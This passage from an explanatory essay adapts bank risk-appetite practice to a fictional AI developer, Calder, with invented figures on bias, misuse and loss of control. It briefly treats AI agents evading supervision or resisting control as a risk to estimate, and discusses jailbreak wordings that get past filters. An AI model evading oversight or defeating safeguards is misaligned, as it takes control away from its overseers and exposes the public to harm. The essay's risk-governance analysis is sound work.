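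In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed scrapping the approach. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* quotes the Committee's complaints about "inherent complexity" and a lack of comparability between banks' models, which had "eroded confidence" in the resulting capital figures. The replacement, finalised in December 2017, is a standard formula. It sets capital at between 12 and 18 per cent of a measure of the bank's size, taken from its financial statements, and adjusts the result for the bank's losses over the previous ten years. A bank with losses at twice the formula's normal level for its size holds about 24 per cent more capital. National regulators can decide whether to use the loss data, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

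*Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) calls the new formula unstable and insensitive to risk. Practitioners also told the trade publication Risk.net that the evidence did not support the Committee's decision (*Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*). Calder could not use the new formula, because it relies on size and past losses and would treat a careful AI developer and a reckless one alike until one of them caused a disaster.

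Many banks kept their models for a different purpose. ORX, an association that studies operational risk for banks, reported in *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) that many of its members saw a chance to adapt them for day-to-day risk management. The models had failed to give regulators precise, comparable figures, and banks had gained from lowering those figures, but the models could still help a bank think about which losses to prevent. Calder wants its estimates for that use, but it should remember the earlier failure, because a product team eager for a release also gains from a low number.

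### How researchers estimate AI risk today

The most detailed public attempt to do something similar for AI concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each they estimated:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

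To succeed, an attacker has to get into a network, move around inside it and avoid detection. The researchers estimated the probability of each necessary step, assuming the previous one had succeeded, and multiplied these probabilities to get the overall chance of success.

The researchers first estimated every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Then they asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock up a firm's data and demand payment. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make about 50 estimates. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each, discussed their differences in a workshop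 and then estimated again.

That took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had an AI model simulate five experts instead. When they compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

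Much of that spread comes from multiplying estimates together. If someone's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 60 per cent too low, their estimate of the total will be about a sixteenth of the true figure.

The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data justified, so those decreases are probably not real. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures but think the comparisons can help people set priorities. That seems a fair reading of their evidence, at least for the scenario that human experts assessed.

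Calder would have to adjust the results before putting them in its table. The study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, whereas Calder needs to estimate residual risk. The study also leaves out new defences. The experts estimated average damage, but Murray and colleagues suspect that a few extreme attacks account for much of the true average and that modelling them separately would be more accurate.

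There is far less data on loss of control than on hacking. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. An assessor traces how the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach might each lead to harm. The assessor then places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and records the evidence and assumptions. Bands that span whole orders of magnitude suit such limited evidence, which may justify an estimate of "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" but not "1 in 3,400".

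*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a probability into three parts: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Calder's staff adapt this for loss of control. They guess a 1-in-10 chance that their agents will become able and inclined to evade supervision this year, a 1-in-10 chance that such agents would succeed, and a 1-in-10 chance that success would lead to a trillion-dollar disaster. Multiplying these guesses gives the 1 in 1,000 in the table. If each guess is too low by a factor of just over two, the true figure is 1 in 100. Reasonable people can easily differ that much on all three guesses, which is how Calder's staff ended up a hundredfold apart.

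Some researchers think effort is better spent on methods other than quantitative estimation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered quantitative modelling but chose methods that map who controls a system and how that control could fail. At Calder, this might reveal that an engineer can order the agents to stop but cannot confirm that they did. That would be useful to know, even though it would not provide a probability for the table.

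Another option is to ask many experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people about 24 risks, including both discrimination and misaligned AI. For each risk in their own field, participants spread 100 points across five levels of severity. The top level meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. On average, participants gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of reaching that level within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 28 per cent. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so Calder can learn little from it about how far the whole panel might be wrong.

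A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year. If Calder's systems accounted for one-fiftieth of the world's risk, its share would be roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as the invented figure for catastrophic misuse. But forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since one tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Calder can use the survey to check that its own figure is not an outlier, but not to narrow the range.

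### Dangers that nobody has listed

A sum over scenarios includes only the scenarios that somebody thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers make this mistake throughout their safety policies. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the three writers speak for themselves. In the five frameworks they reviewed, all available in March 2025, developers listed foreseeable dangers and planned for those, but did not estimate the chance that they had missed a danger or would fail to detect one. Against an opponent that is good at finding gaps, covering 99 per cent of the possible routes may stop only 1 per cent of attacks.

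Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of total risk that includes unforeseen risks, even if that part is a guess.

They also point out that developers do not know how bad the worst outcome could be. Somebody chose Calder's $1 trillion ceiling, which equals 100,000 deaths at $10 million a life. At the same rate, the death of all 8 billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would add $80 billion to Calder's expected harm, more than fifty times the total for the rest of the table. The directors would then be basing their decision almost entirely on a probability that no one can check.

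The best reply is that setting priorities may only require models to rank safeguards in the same order. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledges that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, and that nobody can test a model of catastrophe against outcomes without waiting for the catastrophes. But two models can produce widely different estimates of total damage and still rank one safeguard above another.

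This works only if the missing dangers would not change the order, and they might. People have studied hiring discrimination for decades, so a huge surprise there is unlikely. They have little experience of AI agents that resist control, so most large surprises are probably in the loss-of-control row. Calder's estimates can therefore support putting more than 15 people on loss of control, but are much weaker evidence for putting fewer there.

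Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. Calder could base the size of its buffer on past incidents. Suppose its staff review 20 serious incidents in the industry and find that five were of a kind missing from their own list of hazards. The list captured three-quarters of the incidents, so they raise their estimates of catastrophic harm by a third. This method is crude because it extrapolates from survivable incidents to catastrophic ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also calls for testers, some from outside the company, to search for hazards without a predefined list, which might uncover a few of the unknown dangers.

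Publishing a poor estimate can help to improve it. According to SaferAI's essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the first risk estimates for nuclear plants were also poor, but producing them led experts to reveal their methods, invite criticism and learn more about how reactors fail. This precedent is encouraging, though nuclear engineers understood the parts of a reactor, and reactors did not behave differently when inspected. Misuse adds a further difficulty, because people can read a risk assessment and change their plans in response. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists research their options before choosing.

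### Putting a price on discrimination

Another objection to the $100 in the bias row is that no amount of money can represent a violation of someone's rights. A woman whom an employer rejects because of her name loses some expected income, but she also suffers unequal treatment, which is wrong whether or not she would have got the job. Many laws against discrimination contain no exemption for employers who do a great deal of good elsewhere. People can also agree on how often a ranking produces each outcome and still disagree about what counts as fair, so probabilities alone cannot settle whether the ranking is discriminatory.

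An average can also hide who bears the harm. Calder would get the same $200 million if 2,000,000 people lost $100 each or if 20,000 people lost $10,000 each because employers using the same model repeatedly turned them down. Most people would find the second case worse.

Saeri and colleagues used one severity scale for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, unequal treatment and damage to democracy, but they acknowledge that the levels may not match. For example, their scale put an authoritarian government that could never be removed in the same category as one million deaths, although it might belong with 100 million. Jackson and colleagues leave algorithmic bias out of their study, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up over time. Because the research on estimating AI risk is mostly about catastrophes, Calder will have to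 use discrimination law and employment economics to fill in the frequent harms in its table.

Even if Calder refuses to set a price on a biased ranking, it still has to choose which harms to prevent. Suppose an engineer could prevent either 250 frauds, which would cost $1 million in total, or 10,000 biased rankings. If Calder assigns the engineer to bias, it has in effect valued preventing each biased ranking at $100 or more. Stating that price explicitly at least lets applicants and their advocates dispute it.

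Calder could instead keep separate scales, counting deaths, money and rights violations in different columns. This prevents a large sum in one column from cancelling a wrong in another, but the directors must still choose between columns when staff are short. Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, a company rates each use of AI on ordered levels and can veto it. The company also calculates expected loss as an extra check, which never overrides a veto. Campos and colleagues suggest describing a harm in words when its severity is hard to measure, and putting a number only on its probability. Jackson and colleagues also discuss red lines, which prohibit an outcome instead of weighing it against others.

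A mixture makes sense for Calder. Its staff keep the dollar table and add a column for how many people the model treats unequally and how often it affects the same person. Beside each doubtful figure, they write the value at which the order of the harms would change. Bias would rank above loss of control if the probability of loss of control were under 1 in 5,000, or if that probability stayed at the original 1 in 1,000 but each biased ranking did more than $500 of harm. A director who thinks a $100 price is insulting to the applicants can now ask whether $500 would be fairer and, if so, what Calder would do differently.

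## Writing the risk appetite statement

Calder's directors now have an estimate of how much harm the company's model does, but they can't calculate how much is acceptable. Some people would call $200 million a year of harm from biased rankings a scandal, while others would tolerate it for a tool that saves employers a great deal of work. A bank's directors make this choice and record it in the risk appetite statement.

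The Financial Stability Board expects the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer to develop the statement with the directors, who then approve it. A good statement sets limits using measures that staff can divide among teams and add back together, and it includes the directors' written reasons. The directors also link the statement to the business plan and to pay, check that each business line's strategy fits it, and test which events would push the company outside it.

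The directors should also write down the assumptions behind the plan. The most important one at Calder is the number of customers. If the model sorts twice as many job applications, it does about twice as much harm, so a limit that looked generous in January may be too tight by December. Executives will then ask for a limit on harm per application. A limit on total harm suits Calder better, because a per-application limit would let the total grow with sales without anyone having decided that it should.

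### What banks did badly

The Senior Supervisors Group found in 2010 that none of the fourteen institutions it interviewed had a complete framework. Most had a risk appetite statement, but more than half said theirs had been in force for a year or less. Many boards took little part in writing the statement, and most accepted whatever information managers chose to send them. One director complained that he could not rely on many of his colleagues to help him think through difficult risks.

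The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) described how, before the financial crisis, boards received huge amounts of information they could not easily understand and deferred too much to managers. By 2013 firms had made good progress in defining directors' responsibilities, but nearly half still fell short on at least one of the supervisors' criteria for risk management departments. The review called for more work on risk appetite from both firms and national authorities. Supervisors also found risk appetite statements hard to judge. One supervisor quoted anonymously in Tapestry Networks' *Enabling more effective risk appetite frameworks* (2013) had read many large banks' statements and said, "I have only seen one doing a decent job on risk appetite." Another was reluctant to describe a good statement because they worried that banks would think it was the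 only way to write one.

Calder's directors can avoid some of this by deciding what they want to receive. When their staff send a 140-page pack, the directors return it and ask for one page on each harm, with the estimate, the range of opinion among staff, the most worried person's reasons and at least two possible limits, so that they have to choose. The Financial Stability Board tells supervisors to check board minutes for signs that directors "rubber stamped" a proposal, and a rejected draft is good evidence that they did not.

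Directors who have worked on a limit may also defend it better. The Senior Supervisors Group visited one firm whose board was closely involved in risk. At the height of the crisis, a business there exceeded its limit on trading risk and asked for a higher one. The board's risk committee refused, and its chair spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the business was back within its limit. This is a single case, and such an involved board might have refused even without a risk appetite statement.

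### Numbers, words and zero tolerance

The statement should set a numerical limit for a risk if staff can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether they are near that limit. Calder's staff can do this, at least roughly, for every harm in their table, but not for large-scale manipulation, so the statement describes the limit for that risk in words.

A statement without figures can still constrain people. A bank might write that it focuses on lending to households, tolerates some lending to large companies and hedges its market risk. A manager who wants to double the bank's lending to large companies would know that the proposal doesn't fit. For manipulation, Calder's directors write that the company will not sell any product designed to change people's political opinions until staff have estimated the harm and the directors have set a limit. A salesperson can tell whether a contract breaks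 that rule.

"Zero tolerance" is often misused in risk appetite statements. A bank that handles millions of payments a day will pass on some criminals' money even if it declares zero tolerance for money laundering, and it could prevent this entirely only by closing. The phrase makes sense for conduct that the bank controls. For example, the bank can forbid employees to knowingly open accounts for launderers and commit to investigating every case it finds.

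Similarly, Calder would have to withdraw its hiring product to achieve zero biased rankings. If the directors do not intend to do that, promising zero tolerance teaches staff to ignore the statement. They can, however, forbid unauthorized shutdowns of the program that monitors the company's AI agents, and require a report to the board after each one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a rule of this type, which says that any non-disparagement agreement with departing staff will not stop them from raising safety concerns.

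### A bank's shareholders pay first

A bank's risk capacity is largely its capital, which belongs to its shareholders. They bought their shares knowing they could lose the money, and they receive the profits if the bank does well. Losses reach depositors or taxpayers only after the capital is gone. Those people never agreed to the bank's risks, which is one reason regulators set a minimum level of capital. The bank's directors therefore choose their risk appetite within a limit that regulators set to protect outsiders.

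Calder has no comparable cushion. Selling everything it owns would raise $20 billion, enough to cover a fifth of the $100 billion attack in its harm table and a fiftieth of the $1 trillion disaster. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

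Capital also fails as a measure of how much catastrophic risk Calder may take, because its owners can lose no more than the company's value, however many people die. The other part of the definition of capacity, an organisation's obligations, is more useful. Calder reaches its capacity when any further risk would exceed what it has a right to impose on outsiders. Bank supervisors' guidance does little to help find that point. The Financial Stability Board wants directors to consider customers, shareholders and regulatory requirements when they set the total level of risk, but outsiders such as rejected job applicants are neither customers nor shareholders of Calder.

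### Whose appetite counts?

The case for letting the company decide is mainly practical. Its staff know the model best and can act within hours, and outsiders know whom to blame. A company can also widen the range of interests its directors must consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint and remove a majority of the directors.

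This goes further than an ordinary company's duties, but directors who must balance interests still choose how much weight to give each one. The founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the people whom a catastrophe would kill have no vote. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

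Regulators can claim to act for those people, and they can bind every developer at once. They already set limits for other dangerous industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has advised since 2001 that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. But a regulator knows less about a model than its developer does, and it answers to one country's government, although a pathogen would cross borders. A government may also abuse the power. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz worries that officials with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. The worry is plausible. Nolan recounts that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous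 weapons. A district court later called the government's actions retaliatory, though an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The public has the strongest claim to set the risk appetite, because its members bear the harm. Requiring every individual's consent is unworkable because one objector could veto any technology, so the practical proposal is a panel of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate. Ireland asked 99 randomly selected citizens to consider abortion law before its 2018 referendum. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. A panel on risk appetite would have the harder task of deciding how large a chance of mass death, if any, is acceptable in return for what AI offers.

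A panel's answer may depend on who briefs it. If Calder's staff wrote the briefing, they could get different answers by describing the same risk as "1 in 10,000 a year" or as "nearly 1 in 100 over a century". A panel drawn from one country also would not represent the rest of the world. These are reasons to let independent people run the panel and to treat its answer as advice.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), business school dean Bhaskar Chakravorti proposes a less demanding way to involve the public. He wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone other than its investors. The company would have to disclose, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The model for this is a register, compiled with Oxfam, of 103 AI risks and who was harmed, such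 as people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. Such a register would bring frequent harms to the directors' attention, but it is a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened because it draws on harms people have already suffered.

Calder can give each group a different job. The law sets the maximum risk the company may take, as capital rules do for a bank. A public panel advises on how far below that maximum the company should stay. The directors choose the limits and publish their reasons wherever they accept more risk than the panel would. This arrangement is weak if the law sets no numerical limit, which is usually the case for catastrophic harms.

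### What counts as a catastrophe

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe has no clear meaning until the directors define how severe an event must be to count as one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk by the damage a single incident could do and by its cause. The cause must be a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks, but it does not set a maximum probability.

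Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. The four definitions below would classify the same events differently.

| Definition | What counts | Attack kills 60 people | Attack kills 5,000 people | Biased rankings reject a million applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Yes | Yes | No |
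| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | No | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | Significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |

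A 1-in-10,000 limit is much stricter under SB 53's definition than under Anthropic's, because attacks that kill 60 people are more likely than attacks that threaten civilisation. Developers can also make a limit stricter or looser by redefining the harm, even if the probability stays the same. When Mowshowitz reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, its threshold for new biological weapons was damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic had lowered the threshold to damage comparable to COVID-19's or worse, so the policy covers more weapons.

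Securities filings contain another kind of risk description. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's October filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and put in place safety measures. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete".

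Mills calls the filing unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, since most of its 90 pages of risks cover matters such as competition, computing contracts and lawsuits. As Chakravorti points out, even harms to society appear as possible harm to Anthropic. Risk factors warn investors about what might happen, but do not commit a company to keeping any of it below a given level. Calder's lawyers could paste a similar list into the risk appetite statement without the directors deciding anything.

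### Absolute and marginal risk

The directors also have to decide whether to measure Calder's risk in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is all the risk that comes from a system, while marginal risk is what the system adds to a baseline, such as the risk from competitors' models.

Suppose that rivals' models already create a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. On its own, Calder's model would create a 0.1 per cent chance, or 1 in 1,000. But most attackers who could use Calder's model could use a rival's instead, so releasing it raises the total only to 0.21 per cent. Its marginal risk is 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. If the directors' limit is 1 in 10,000, the same model is ten times over the limit by the absolute measure and just within it by the marginal one. (All these figures are invented.)

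In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company no longer commits to reaching those levels regardless of what competitors do. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

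Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The danger to the world comes from all developers together, so each one's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

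Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this escape clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

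Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They agree that the collective-action problem is real, and prefer honesty about constraints to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also see value in the risk reports Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which must cover absolute risk as well as any argument about marginal risk. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Yet they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They suggest Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

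Mowshowitz criticizes the new policy much more harshly. It calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic judges its own argument, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. Nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release. Anthropic promises to hold itself to the industry-wide standard if it has a clear lead, and to match competitors that have strong safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that the policy doesn't cover the most likely case, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards.

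The collective-action argument is sound within limits, and the directors should know if Calder's withdrawal would barely change the chance of an attack. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. Each treats its rivals' models as part of a baseline it cannot change, and its own model then becomes part of theirs, so all the baselines can rise together. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and any developer may release a model that raises it by no more than a tenth. After five developers have released five models each, the risk could reach almost 11 times its starting level (1.1^25), or about 1 in 900, without anyone breaking the rule.

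Bank supervisors recognised a similar danger. The Financial Stability Board accepts that banks may consider their peers when setting risk limits, but advises against basing limits strictly on that comparison. The Senior Supervisors Group adds that a framework stops being useful if a firm keeps changing its goals to justify each new opportunity, and wants every change recorded. Anthropic has one such protection in version 3.4, which requires approval from both the board and the trust, rather than only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, if a marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

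Even if each company sets an absolute limit, the risks add up across companies. If each of the twelve developers on METR's list accepted a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophic misuse and the same chance of loss of control, the chance of at least one such event would be about 1 in 400 a year, assuming the risks are independent. Only somebody with authority over all twelve could set a limit on the total and divide it among them.

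### Calder's statement

The directors choose absolute limits. The table shows their statement beside the first draft from Calder's communications department.

| Subject (all figures invented) | First draft | Statement the directors approve |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | We have zero tolerance for discrimination. | At most $80 million a year of remaining harm. |
| Everyday misuse | We have a low appetite for fraud. | At most $80 million a year of remaining harm. |
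| Catastrophic misuse | Safety is our highest priority. | At most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an attack causing $100 billion or more of damage. |
| Loss of control | We deploy models only when the benefits outweigh the risks. | At most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a disaster on the scale of $1 trillion. |
| Manipulation | We monitor emerging risks. | No product designed to change political opinions until we have an estimate and a limit. |
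| Whose harm counts | We value all our stakeholders. | Harm to anyone outside Calder, whether or not Calder would have to pay for it. |
| Competitors | We follow industry best practice. | A rival's behaviour does not change a limit. Directors may vote for a temporary exception, and must publish the reason and an end date. |

The communications draft would offend nobody, and Calder could do anything and still comply with it. The draft would let the head of research release a model that doubles the chance of losing control, as long as the head of research believes that the benefits outweigh the risks. If a manager had one engineer to assign to either bias or fraud, the draft would point to bias, because it forbids any discrimination and expresses a low appetite for fraud. It would still point to bias if bias had almost vanished and fraud had tripled. A useful test for each sentence is whether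 anyone can describe something Calder might plausibly do that would break it.

On its current estimates, Calder exceeds all four numerical limits. To meet them, it has to cut harm from bias and harm from everyday misuse by 60 per cent each, and the chance of each catastrophe by 90 per cent. If Calder met every limit exactly, its expected harm would fall from $1.5 billion a year to $270 million.

The limits contain a value judgement that the directors ought to acknowledge. At its limit, catastrophic misuse would have an expected harm of $10 million a year, an eighth of what they allow for bias. They are stricter about misuse because of its tail risk. Even at that limit, its average harm in the worst 1 per cent of years would be $1 billion. A director who cares only about expected harm could reasonably argue for a looser limit on catastrophic misuse and a tighter one on bias.

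People outside the company could argue that the catastrophic limits are far too loose. Calder's staff value a life at $10 million, so a $100 billion attack is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. If the tolerable chance shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, the British figure for industrial accidents implies a limit of 1 in a million a year, which is 100 times stricter than Calder's 1 in 10,000. The directors reply that nobody could show that a model met the stricter limit, so adopting it would mean withdrawing the product. That may justify either choosing 1 in 10,000 or withdrawing the product. The directors record the comparison in the statement, where a regulator or a public panel can challenge it.

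## Turning the statement into thresholds that can be measured

Calder's directors have agreed to accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that does $100 billion or more in damage. The head of misuse can't measure this probability directly, but she can see how well the model scored on a test of weapons knowledge and how many of last month's practice attacks got past the safeguards. The limit will change what she does only if somebody works out which of these results would put Calder over it.

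### From a probability to a test score

Campos and colleagues propose that a developer start with a tolerance threshold. The developer then picks a key risk indicator, a measurement that signals how large the risk is, and works out how well its safeguards must perform once a model reaches a set level on it. A key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests the safeguards stop, measures this performance. In a fictional example, the developer aims to keep the chance of $500 million of damage below 1 per cent a year, so a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, triggers a specified level of security.

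Any two of these quantities determine the third. If a developer knows its tolerance and what its model can do, it can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. If it knows its tolerance and the best safeguards it can build, it can calculate how capable a model it may develop. Campos and colleagues think developers will usually need the second calculation, because they have few ways to reduce the gravest risks. They think a developer that cannot reach the required control level should pause development until it can.

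To connect a test score to real harm, the developer needs a step-by-step model of an attack, like those that researchers have built for cyberattacks. For instance, experts could judge which hacking tasks a model must complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal gang's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Scores on a test made up of those tasks would correspond to a real-world risk, unlike scores on most tests of AI models. Campos and colleagues concede that links between test scores and real harm are still hard to establish.

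Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give that difficulty more weight. They too want developers to define how much risk is too much and use that limit to set capability thresholds. But because risk estimates are so unreliable, they would have developers rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They also worry that a strict rule based on estimated risk would reward whoever produced the lowest estimate.

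The two proposals would lead to different decisions if Calder's model scored just below a capability threshold while the staff's best estimate of the risk was above the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues would let the directors weigh the estimate against other considerations, whereas Campos and colleagues would not let them proceed. Both proposals, however, need a numerical risk threshold, because with only a capability threshold Calder would know when to strengthen its safeguards but not by how much.

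### Twenty attempts a year

Calder's staff estimate that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt to use the model for a catastrophic attack, and that each would have a 1-in-200 chance of success if nothing hindered it. (These figures, like all of Calder's, are invented.) That makes 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts leave 0.001 a year, which is the 1-in-1,000 figure in Calder's harm table. The directors' tolerance is ten times stricter, so the safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent.

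Share that safeguards must stop = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts × chance of success)

The chance of success depends on what the model can do, so the staff work with outside biologists and security experts to estimate roughly how likely success is at each score on their weapons test.

| Score on weapons test (all figures invented) | Chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds | Attacks a year without safeguards | Share safeguards must stop | Trials without a failure |
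|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.0001 | None | None |
| 20% to 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 300 |
| 50% to 80% | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| Over 80% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 99.99% | 30,000 |

Calder's model scores 64 per cent, which puts it in the third row.

The last column shows how much testing is needed to show that the safeguards are good enough. If they let through one attempt in 1,000, the chance that they stop all *n* attempts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. So if testers run 3,000 independent trials and none succeeds, Calder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed when none succeeds. If one trial does succeed, Calder needs about 4,700 in total to reach the same conclusion.

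Good safeguards can easily fail this test. Safeguards that let through one attempt in 2,000, half the rate the tolerance allows, have a nearly four in five chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Safeguards that let through a tenth of the allowed rate would still fail the test about one time in four.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so the directors may want a buffer for unforeseen attacks here too. Keeping half the tolerance in reserve would raise the requirement to 99.95 per cent and the number of trials to 6,000.

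### Attackers do not behave like coin tosses

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the next. But real attackers try again when a request fails. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of requests and each new wording has a separate chance of getting through, someone who sends 1,000 wordings has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Each trial therefore has to be a whole campaign by a determined tester. At two days each, 3,000 campaigns would take all 20 people on Calder's weapons team more than a year.

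Attackers also copy one another. A trick that works once will probably work again, so 3,000 trials that reuse ten known tricks are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. When somebody posts a new trick online, the share of attempts that Calder stops could fall from 99.9 per cent to almost nothing until engineers fix it. One-thousandth of a year is less than nine hours, so a reliable trick that circulates for nine hours a year would use up the entire tolerance even if the safeguards were perfect the rest of the time. Attackers who had been waiting for such a trick would also all strike during those hours.

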